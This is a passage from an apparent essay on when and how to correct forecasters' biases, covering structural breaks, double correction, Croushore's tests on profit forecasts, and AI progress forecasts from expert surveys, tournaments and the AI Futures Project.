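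Without sharing, a source that does badly for a long time ends up with almost no weight. Suppose the weaker of two sources has fallen to a weight of one in a million. If conditions change and each outcome then triples its odds, it needs 13 outcomes to overtake the other. With sharing at α = 0.05, its weight can't fall below 2.5%, and it needs only four.

The rule comes with a guarantee for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumptions about noise or drift. It compares the combined forecast with the best sequence of sources chosen in hindsight. For T questions and k switches between sources, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, show that the extra loss is at most

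c × [(k + 1) ln n + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))]

The constant c is 1 for a logarithmic score and can be ½ for the Brier score. The first term covers the added loss from having to find the right source in each stretch, and the other two cover the added loss from having to find the dates of the switches. With the best choice of α, the bound grows roughly as k ln n + k ln(T/k), so the added loss from not knowing the dates rises only slowly with the length of the record.

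For a short record, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. With three sources, one switch and 24 yes-or-no questions, the bound on the extra Brier score is 3.2 in total, or 0.13 per question, which is more than the average score of the best methods in the geopolitical tournament. With 2,400 questions, the bound falls to about 0.002 per question. The rule may still do well on 24 questions, but the guarantee is little reason to expect that it will.

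Bousquet and Warmuth changed the second step to suit conditions that recur. Their version divides the shared weight according to the weights of earlier periods, so a source that once did well can regain weight quickly. This could suit stock analysts' earnings forecasts, whose bias nearly vanished and then returned. Writing about windows, Pesaran and Timmermann similarly point out that if a second break undoes the first, the oldest data can be more useful than the data from between the breaks.

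### Choosing the date

A break date fixed in advance by an outside event is much better evidence than one picked after looking at the errors. Suppose an expert has no bias and makes six errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the analyst decided beforehand that a break might follow the third error, only two of the 64 possible sequences would show a perfect break there (three pluses then three minuses, or the reverse), a chance of 3%. If the analyst can choose the date afterwards, there are five possible dates and two directions, so ten sequences show a perfect break, a chance of 16%. In all ten, the estimated shift is 2, although the bias never changed.

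Testing more dates produces more false breaks. A simple, cautious remedy is to multiply the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, by the number of dates considered. For the invented record, the difference between the old and new averages has a p-value of 0.00026 if the date was fixed in advance. Multiplying by the 23 possible dates gives 0.006, so the break is still statistically significant after a search of all the dates, provided that the last four errors are independent.

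Tying the break to an outside event doesn't remove the problem if the analyst can choose among many events. Adams and MacKay mark three on their chart of share returns from 1972 to 1975: the conviction of two Watergate conspirators, the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. An analyst looking for the cause of a change in those years could have picked any of these, or several others. The date is convincing only if the analyst names it and explains why it should matter to this kind of question before calculating the errors. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious candidate for AI forecasts, but an analyst could choose the release of an earlier or later model instead.

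Some forecasts are made before the break but resolve after it. If the break came in 2022, an example is a 2021 forecast on a question that resolved in 2024. As with fading, the analyst should date these forecasts by when they were made. Their errors show that the event was a surprise, but only forecasts made after the event measure the current bias. Excluding earlier forecasts can leave very few errors to work with, especially for long-range questions.

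Whether it is worse to date a break too early or too late depends on the size of the shift. If the analyst dates the break in the invented record two errors too early and averages the last six errors, the expected squared miss is 0.61, compared with 0.25 for the correct date. Dating it two errors too late leaves only two errors to average and gives 0.50. If the shift were 1 instead of 2, the early date would give 0.28 and the late one would still give 0.50. An analyst who is unsure of the date therefore does better to lean toward the earlier one if the shift is probably small, and toward the later one if it is probably large.

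### Keeping the size and dropping the sign

A break can change an expert's average error without changing the scatter around it. The analyst can then keep the old estimate of the scatter, even though the old errors no longer indicate which way the expert will err.

This matters most for the range around a corrected forecast. A standard deviation estimated from four errors is very rough. If the estimate is 1, the 95% range for the next forecast, after correcting with the four-error average, is ±3.6. Combining the scatter of the old errors around their own average with the scatter of the new errors around theirs narrows the range to ±2.3 and leaves the central forecast unchanged.

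The old average can also show how large a bias is plausible. An analyst might conclude from a past bias of +1 that the new one is probably about as large but could have either sign. Before any new errors arrive, the analyst would then make no correction but use a wider range. If the noise and the unknown bias each have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% range is ±2.8, compared with ±2.0 for an expert known to be unbiased. On a natural-log scale, these ranges correspond to factors of 16 and 7 in either direction. Once the four new errors arrive, the same assumption shrinks the estimated bias from their average of −1 to −0.8.

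The scatter may change too, but four errors are too few to test this well. A standard test at the 5% level would detect an increase only if the variance of the four errors were almost four times that of the 20 old ones. If an event plausibly made outcomes harder to predict, the analyst should widen the range without waiting for proof.

Sometimes a break changes only the scatter of an expert's errors. Pesaran and Timmermann show that if the average stays the same and the scatter grows, the analyst should use the whole record to estimate the average but only the recent data to set the range. Adams and MacKay similarly model share returns with an average fixed at zero and a variance that jumps. If an expert is still right on average but now misses by twice as much, the forecasts need wider ranges, and correcting the central forecast for the last few misses would only add noise.

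## Leaving forecasts uncorrected because forecasters adjust themselves

In the four approaches described so far, the analyst changes the expert's new forecast. The fifth approach is to leave it alone. This can be right even when past errors show a clear bias, because the bias may have become clear too late to be useful, or the expert may have noticed it and already allowed for it.

In economics, the theory of rational expectations implies that forecasters will correct their own biases, because they use all the information they have, including their past errors. If those errors followed a pattern that an outsider could use to improve the forecasts, the forecasters could use it first. They also know things the outsider doesn't, such as why a forecast failed and what they have changed since.

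The argument for leaving forecasts uncorrected applies only to forecasters who want their average error to be zero. Croushore (2025) points out in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* that a biased forecast can be the best choice for someone who considers errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. Such a forecaster may know about the bias and keep it, in which case an analyst who wants an unbiased forecast should still correct for it.

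### Correcting the same bias twice

Let b be the bias in an expert's first judgement. Suppose the expert knows b and subtracts it before publishing, and the analyst then subtracts it again:

first judgement = outcome + b + noise

published forecast = first judgement − b = outcome + noise

corrected forecast = published forecast − b = outcome − b + noise

The analyst has taken an unbiased forecast and given it a bias as large as the original one, in the opposite direction.

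An expert may also correct only part of their bias. If they remove a share s of the original bias b, the published forecast has a bias of (1 − s)b, and an analyst who then subtracts all of b leaves a bias of −sb. So even if the analyst estimates b perfectly, the correction reduces the size of the bias only if the expert has removed less than half of it.

The risk of correcting a forecast twice depends on when the expert began to adjust for their bias. If they already did so in the recorded forecasts, the errors average close to zero and the analyst has little to subtract. Double correction happens when the expert began adjusting after making those forecasts, because the analyst then subtracts a bias that the expert has already removed. This is more likely with long-range questions, whose errors become known years after the forecast.

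In the invented record, the last four errors average −1, and the expert sees them before making the 25th forecast. The table gives the expected squared error of that forecast both if the bias is still −1 and if the expert has removed it completely.

| Correction | Bias still −1 | Bias removed by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last four errors | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Half of that average | 1.31 | 1.31 |

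If these are the only two possibilities, making no correction beats the full correction when the chance that the expert has fully adjusted is above 37.5%. But the half correction is better than both unless the analyst is fairly sure what the expert did. Making no correction is the best of the three only if that chance is above 69%.

### Real-time corrections to profit forecasts

Subtracting a forecaster's average error over a period from their forecasts never increases the squared error for that period, even if the forecaster has no lasting bias. But an analyst can calculate that average only after the period ends. Croushore tested whether a researcher working in real time could have improved the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of corporate profits as a share of GDP. The test covered predictions from 1971 to 2023, each for the quarter in which it was made.

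The test is complicated because the statistics agency keeps revising its profit figures, sometimes decades later. Measured against an early release, about three months after each quarter, the forecasts were too low by 0.05 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Measured against the data available in January 2025, they were too low by 1.2 points, in a period when the profit share ranged from about 4% to 12%. (Croushore subtracts the forecast from the outcome, so these biases are positive in the paper and negative under the convention used here.)

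Croushore tried three methods, which differ in the data they use to measure past errors:

1. The continuously updated method uses the newest figures available on the day of the correction.
2. The benchmark-consistent method uses the last figures published before the agency next redefined its statistics, because forecasters could not have anticipated the new definitions.
3. The vintage-specific method always uses the early release.

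With each method, the researcher averages the errors from the past five or ten years and adjusts the next forecast by that amount. Croushore also tried correcting only when a statistical test found bias, and making only half the correction. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the originals, for ten-year windows. Values below 1 mean the correction helped.

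| Method and target | Every quarter | Only when a test finds bias | Half, every quarter | Half, only when a test finds bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously updated, early release | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.093 | 1.089 |
| Benchmark-consistent, early release | 1.168 | 1.123 | 1.055 | 1.041 |
| Vintage-specific, early release | 1.033 | 1.002 | 1.013 | 1.000 |
| Continuously updated, January 2025 data | 0.934 | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.981 |

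No correction made the forecasts of the early release more accurate. The only substantial improvement was against the January 2025 data, where a full correction every quarter lowered the error by 6.6%. The benchmark-consistent method lowered it by 2.3% on the same target. Later revisions had mostly raised the profit figures, so part of the gap between forecast and outcome persisted for decades. That part of the gap probably reflects how the agency measures profits more than the forecasters' judgement.

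The large losses in the first two rows partly have the same cause. Those methods measured past errors against revised figures, then used the result to correct forecasts of unrevised figures. An analyst of AI forecasts would make the same mistake by measuring past errors under a generous definition of a milestone, then using them to correct a new forecast that uses a strict definition.

The vintage-specific method is a fairer test because it uses the same kind of data throughout. With this method, a full correction every quarter raised the error by 3.3% with ten-year windows and 4.8% with five-year windows. If the true bias were always zero, noise alone would account for about 1.2% and 2.5%. The rest may come from old errors that were misleading by the time the researcher used them. Since these forecasts had almost no average bias to remove, the result is better evidence against correcting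 small, unstable biases than against correcting large ones.

Croushore's explanation is that the bias changes dramatically over time. After a change in the economy, forecasters make a run of similar errors, then understand what happened and improve their methods. By then, the analyst is estimating the bias from a window of past forecasts full of errors that the forecasters have stopped making.

### Changing bias in forecasts of inflation and growth

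Forecasts of US inflation show similar instability. According to Croushore, tests from the 1970s and 1980s cast doubt on whether survey forecasts were rational, but his 2010 study found no bias over a longer sample. The study's inflation results differed substantially from one part of the sample to another. A long-run average error near zero can therefore hide biases that lasted for years.

A correction can fail even if every period has a clear bias. Suppose a forecaster's bias is half a noise standard deviation and reverses sign every five years. An analyst corrects each quarterly forecast using the average of the previous 20 errors. Just after a reversal, the correction doubles the bias, and it doesn't fully match the new bias until the next reversal. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error over the whole cycle is 1.41, compared with 1.25 without correction. Applying half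 the correction lowers the error to 1.30. The full correction would help only if each bias lasted longer than about nine years.

Hindsight also affects how researchers measure a changing bias. The website *Bias Tracker*, which updates a method published by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma in 2022, compares survey forecasts of US inflation and economic growth with forecasts from a neural network that uses only information available in advance. The difference is the estimated bias, so it can be calculated before the outcome is known, and an event that no one could have foreseen doesn't count against the survey. However, any error in the network's forecast also makes the estimated bias less accurate.

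Some researchers report gains from modelling changes in bias. Zanetti Chini (2023), in *Can we estimate macroforecasters' mis-behavior?*, used a modified Kalman filter to estimate how much judgement affects forecasts of US economic growth, and reported more accurate results inside and outside the sample used for fitting. By contrast, Clark and colleagues' model of changing biases did not clearly improve accuracy.

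### Why simple averages are hard to beat

An analyst can also use track records to give better forecasters more weight. In professional surveys, this often does worse than a simple average, as did most of the elaborate methods Capistrán and Timmermann tested.

If two unbiased forecasters have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the ideal weights are 59% and 41%, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.590. Equal weights give 0.610, so even perfect knowledge of the forecasters' skill reduces the variance by only 3%. An analyst who estimates the weights from 24 past errors for each forecaster will get them somewhat wrong, which adds about 0.024 to the ideal variance and brings it to 0.614, slightly worse than equal weights.

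This is an argument against using a short record to choose weights, but a much weaker one against correcting for bias, since equal weighting does not remove a bias that forecasters share. An analyst can weight all forecasters equally and still correct the combined forecast for bias, as Capistrán and Timmermann did with some success.

### Successive forecasts from the AI Futures Project

AI forecasting is a useful test of whether forecasters correct themselves, because some of them publish often and explain why they changed their minds. The AI Futures Project, a research group, is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

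The authors' most likely year, or mode, for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later. A median falls after the mode when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives April 2025 medians of 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

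Several news articles compared Kokotajlo's old mode with newer medians. This makes his revision by January 2026 look like about three and a half years, although his median had moved by only about two and a half. An analyst who recorded the mode as the median in a track record would exaggerate the error in the same way.

The table gives the medians for AGI and for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

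| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians moved later during 2025 partly because the group changed its modelling. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the April model did, in significant part because it assumed AI would help less with AI research before full automation.

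In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated on 12 February that progress on the quantities they could measure was running at about 65% of the pace in their group's scenario. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The scenario's forecasts erred in both directions. They had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue was $18 billion, and the company reached about $20 billion. A single downward correction to the whole scenario would have made the revenue forecast worse.

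By April 2026 the medians were moving earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that AI had improved faster than they expected at coding tasks that it does largely on its own. Their main measure was the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures these horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

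In the next update, an outside correction would have counted the same evidence twice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their August medians after reassessing AI progress at 70 to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and as a result moved his own median one month earlier, to November 2027. An analyst who divided the 15 months until then by 0.75, to correct for the slower progress, would get April 2028. But Kokotajlo's median already took that slower pace into account.

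Lifland made a different kind of adjustment, to allow for unknown flaws in a model. In April 2025 one of the group's models gave December 2028 as the median for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, but Lifland said 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that he still makes this allowance, but a smaller one, because the new model is better tested. An analyst who had recorded only the model's errors should not use them to correct Lifland's own forecasts, which already allow for flaws in the model.

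### METR's estimate and the November revision

New evidence in November 2026 moved the forecasts much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

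In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

On 10 November they published new forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These milestones differ from the ones in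 the table, so the dates don't continue its columns.

An outcome with a forecast probability under 4% suggests that the old forecast was too slow, but how strongly depends on METR's estimate of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3, and the outcome would be less surprising. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

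The group learns from new evidence and from its own errors, and it revises its dates both earlier and later. An analyst who had corrected its January 2026 forecasts for the optimism of the 2025 scenario would have pushed the dates later, just before the forecasters began moving them earlier. A correction based on last year's errors can quickly conflict with new evidence, although the analyst might still have been right, since the milestones haven't arrived.

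### Other forecasters who revised

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, provides a faster test. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

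By 5 March, when Cotra (2026) published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. But with ten months to go, Cotra no longer found 24 hours plausible and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. A lognormal distribution fitted to her January percentiles would have given that outcome about a 1% chance.

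Cotra had adjusted in the right direction in January, but apparently by far too little. If the answer were 100 hours, raising a forecast from 20 hours to 24 would change its error on a natural-log scale from −1.61 to −1.43, removing about 11% of the error. An analyst who left her forecast alone, assuming she had already corrected herself, would have kept the other 89%.

Larger groups have revised upward too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The panel forecast in summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. Its members used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity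 at 8 and agriculture at 9.

The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so changes in membership can't explain the results. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Although both the expert and superforecaster averages rose, 11% of the 264 people in those two groups lowered their forecast by more than one level, and 15% raised it by more than one.

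In the second survey, panellists also forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026, this time at an 80% success rate. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The experts' median was only about 10% higher than that, with almost eight months of the year left. People who had recently raised their view of AI's long-run impact may still have expected too little progress in the short run.

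Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. If forecasters had fully allowed for their biases, errors in the same direction would be less common. But these forecasts all covered the same burst of progress, so they provide much less evidence than the number of forecasters suggests.

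### How to test whether a bias is predictable

A revision shows that a forecaster has responded to something, but not whether the response was the right size. In July 2022, for example, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating AI's progress on two tests. He moved it to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2032 by the end of that year. The first revision looks too small compared with his later views, but those views could be wrong too.

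The most direct test is to repeat Croushore's exercise with AI forecasts. For each new forecast, the analyst calculates a correction from the errors known on the day the forecaster made it, then checks whether the corrected forecast was closer to the outcome than the original. The analyst has to choose the correction rule and the definition of the outcome before seeing the results. Forecasts of AI's impact in 2040 cannot be tested this way until 2040, so the test has to use questions that resolve within months or a few years.

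A test of a correction also needs many separate outcomes, about 32 if the bias is half the standard deviation of the noise. Hundreds of panellists answering one question about 2026 provide only one outcome. The questions should cover several periods, including some in which progress was slower than expected. Otherwise the test may only show that the correction worked during one period of accelerating progress.

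Another test uses revisions, so analysts can run it before outcomes are known. If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict which way their probability for a fixed event will move next. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but expects to say 50% next quarter should already say 50%. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is adjusting too slowly, and an analyst could improve the forecast by moving it further in the direction of the last revision.

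Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier with every change from 2018 to 2022 and later with every change from February 2025 to January 2026, and his forecasts have moved earlier in each update since. These runs are suggestive, but median dates are poorly suited to the test. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, its median date moves one year later for each year it doesn't happen, even though the forecaster has learned nothing that should change the yearly chance. Probabilities for a fixed deadline avoid this problem.

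Even with suitable probabilities, the test needs a lot of data. An analyst needs about 85 pairs of consecutive revisions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between them. One forecaster who updates every quarter would take more than 21 years to produce that many. The analyst could collect them faster by combining questions on different subjects, as long as the same news doesn't drive all the revisions.

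## How AI experts' errors changed before and after chatbots

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious place to look for a change in AI experts' forecasting errors. An analyst can test for one by comparing errors in forecasts made before the release with errors in those made after it. The grouping depends on when a forecast was made, so an October 2022 forecast about test scores in 2024 belongs in the earlier group.

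### Early predictions of human-level AI

Many of the best-known early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass for a person in conversation 30% of the time. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought a small group could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the Dartmouth proposal as one of its five case studies.

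Famous predictions may be famous because they failed, so a systematic collection is more informative. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 onward that two researchers had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance.

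The experts' dates for human-level AI were often 50 years apart. About 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The dates in 15 predictions had already passed without human-level AI, and those predictions had put it about as many years away as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. One likely reason is that people who predict when AI will arrive almost never get feedback that could improve their next prediction.

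The 15 failures don't establish that these forecasters were too optimistic on average. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so a prediction could already have proved too early but not too late. Every known error therefore had to be positive, and the errors of the other 80 predictions were still unknown.

Experts' errors could also change sign without any break if they habitually predict AI in about 20 years. Suppose a forecaster always says "in 20 years" and human-level AI arrives in 2030. Their error is +40 years for a 1970 forecast, zero for a 2010 forecast, and −10 years for a 2020 forecast. The error falls by one year every year, although the forecaster's reasoning never changes and nothing sudden happens in the field.

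### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and mid-2022

Forecasts of AI systems' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, resolve much sooner. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), he compared the first forecasts with the best scores as of 30 June 2022.

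The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge from high school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. In log-odds, the forecast minus the result was −1.94 for MATH and −0.47 for MMLU. Progress in video recognition was also somewhat faster than expected. But the forecasters expected too much progress on the fourth test, which measures how well systems recognise images deliberately altered to cause errors.

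Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more confident than they were. But this limit doesn't fully explain the MATH error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast without the limit. It gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

However, the MATH error depended on a single release. Google published the result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, with an error of +0.66 in log-odds.

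Different groups made very different errors in the second round. In July 2022, after seeing the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and he later scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The actual MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The crowd forecast on the website Metaculus was about as good. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, yet the MMLU score was again far outside their range. Their median in July was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

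All these forecasts came before ChatGPT, and groups forecasting in the same summer differed by more than many changes that an analyst might attribute to a break. The second round covered only MATH and MMLU, leaving out the image test on which forecasters had expected too much progress. The two rounds together therefore make underestimates look more common than they were across the original four tests.

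### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives a broader view of expectations before ChatGPT. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages over four months. They were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

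The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned AI abilities: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), and the date when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
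|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many independent questions. Both groups averaged well below that. The benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they would have resolved regardless of how fast AI progressed, but the Olympiad question had resolved by 2025 only because the medal came early. Without that question, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, which still indicates that both groups underestimated AI progress.

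The experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva sooner. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50% by about the time those forecasts were due. They raised their forecasts in later stages. Three of the four outcomes, or all four if we include the Olympiad, also came from the same wave of improvement in language models, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated surprises would.

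Two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters across all 38 questions. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The results therefore don't show how well either rule would have predicted AI benchmarks, and a no-change forecast of the MATH benchmark would have been much worse than the experts' forecasts.

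### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, so its surveys are the best available way to compare experts before and after ChatGPT's release. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to earlier ones, according to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

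The published dates depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

In 2016 the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In 2022 this date was 2060, and fourteen months later, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. The date for the full automation of all occupations moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. The two questions describe similar abilities, so the 69-year gap between their answers suggests that wording strongly affects the forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey also drew its invitees from six publication venues instead of two.

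Forecasts moved 13 years earlier around the time of ChatGPT, but we can't yet tell how their bias changed because the outcome is still unknown. If machines outperform people at every task in 2040, the revision reduced the error from 20 years too late to 7 years too late. If that happens in 2055, the revision reversed the error, from 5 years too late to 8 years too early.

Shorter-term milestones are more useful, although their dates didn't all move the same way. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the finding that researchers in 2023 expected 21 of 32 such milestones sooner than researchers had in 2022. The 2023 group gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. It is hard to tell exactly when a task becomes feasible for AI, because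 a system may be able to do it long before anyone tries it.

One milestone is much easier to date. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 median forecast for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd gives the median from the December 2024 survey as about 2054, so the forecast date was no closer after a second year of chatbots. The survey question's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

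If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the forecast, made less than two years before the event, has an error of about −28 years. Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that progress is much harder to date when it depends on new insights than when it depends on steady work, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. On a similar question, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose panel included 339 experts, forecast a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That still looks much too slow, but it put the likely date at least 14 years earlier than the survey did.

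### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025, so all its errors come from after ChatGPT's release. Todd, who joined in August 2025, compared his and others' forecasts with results up to October 2026. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a competitive programming test, and the time horizon is METR's, at an 80% success rate.

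| Quantity and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
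| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, more than three years after they got close to that level. His time-horizon forecast of six hours was better than most. Longer-range forecasts suggest that some experts remained cautious even after many of these results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

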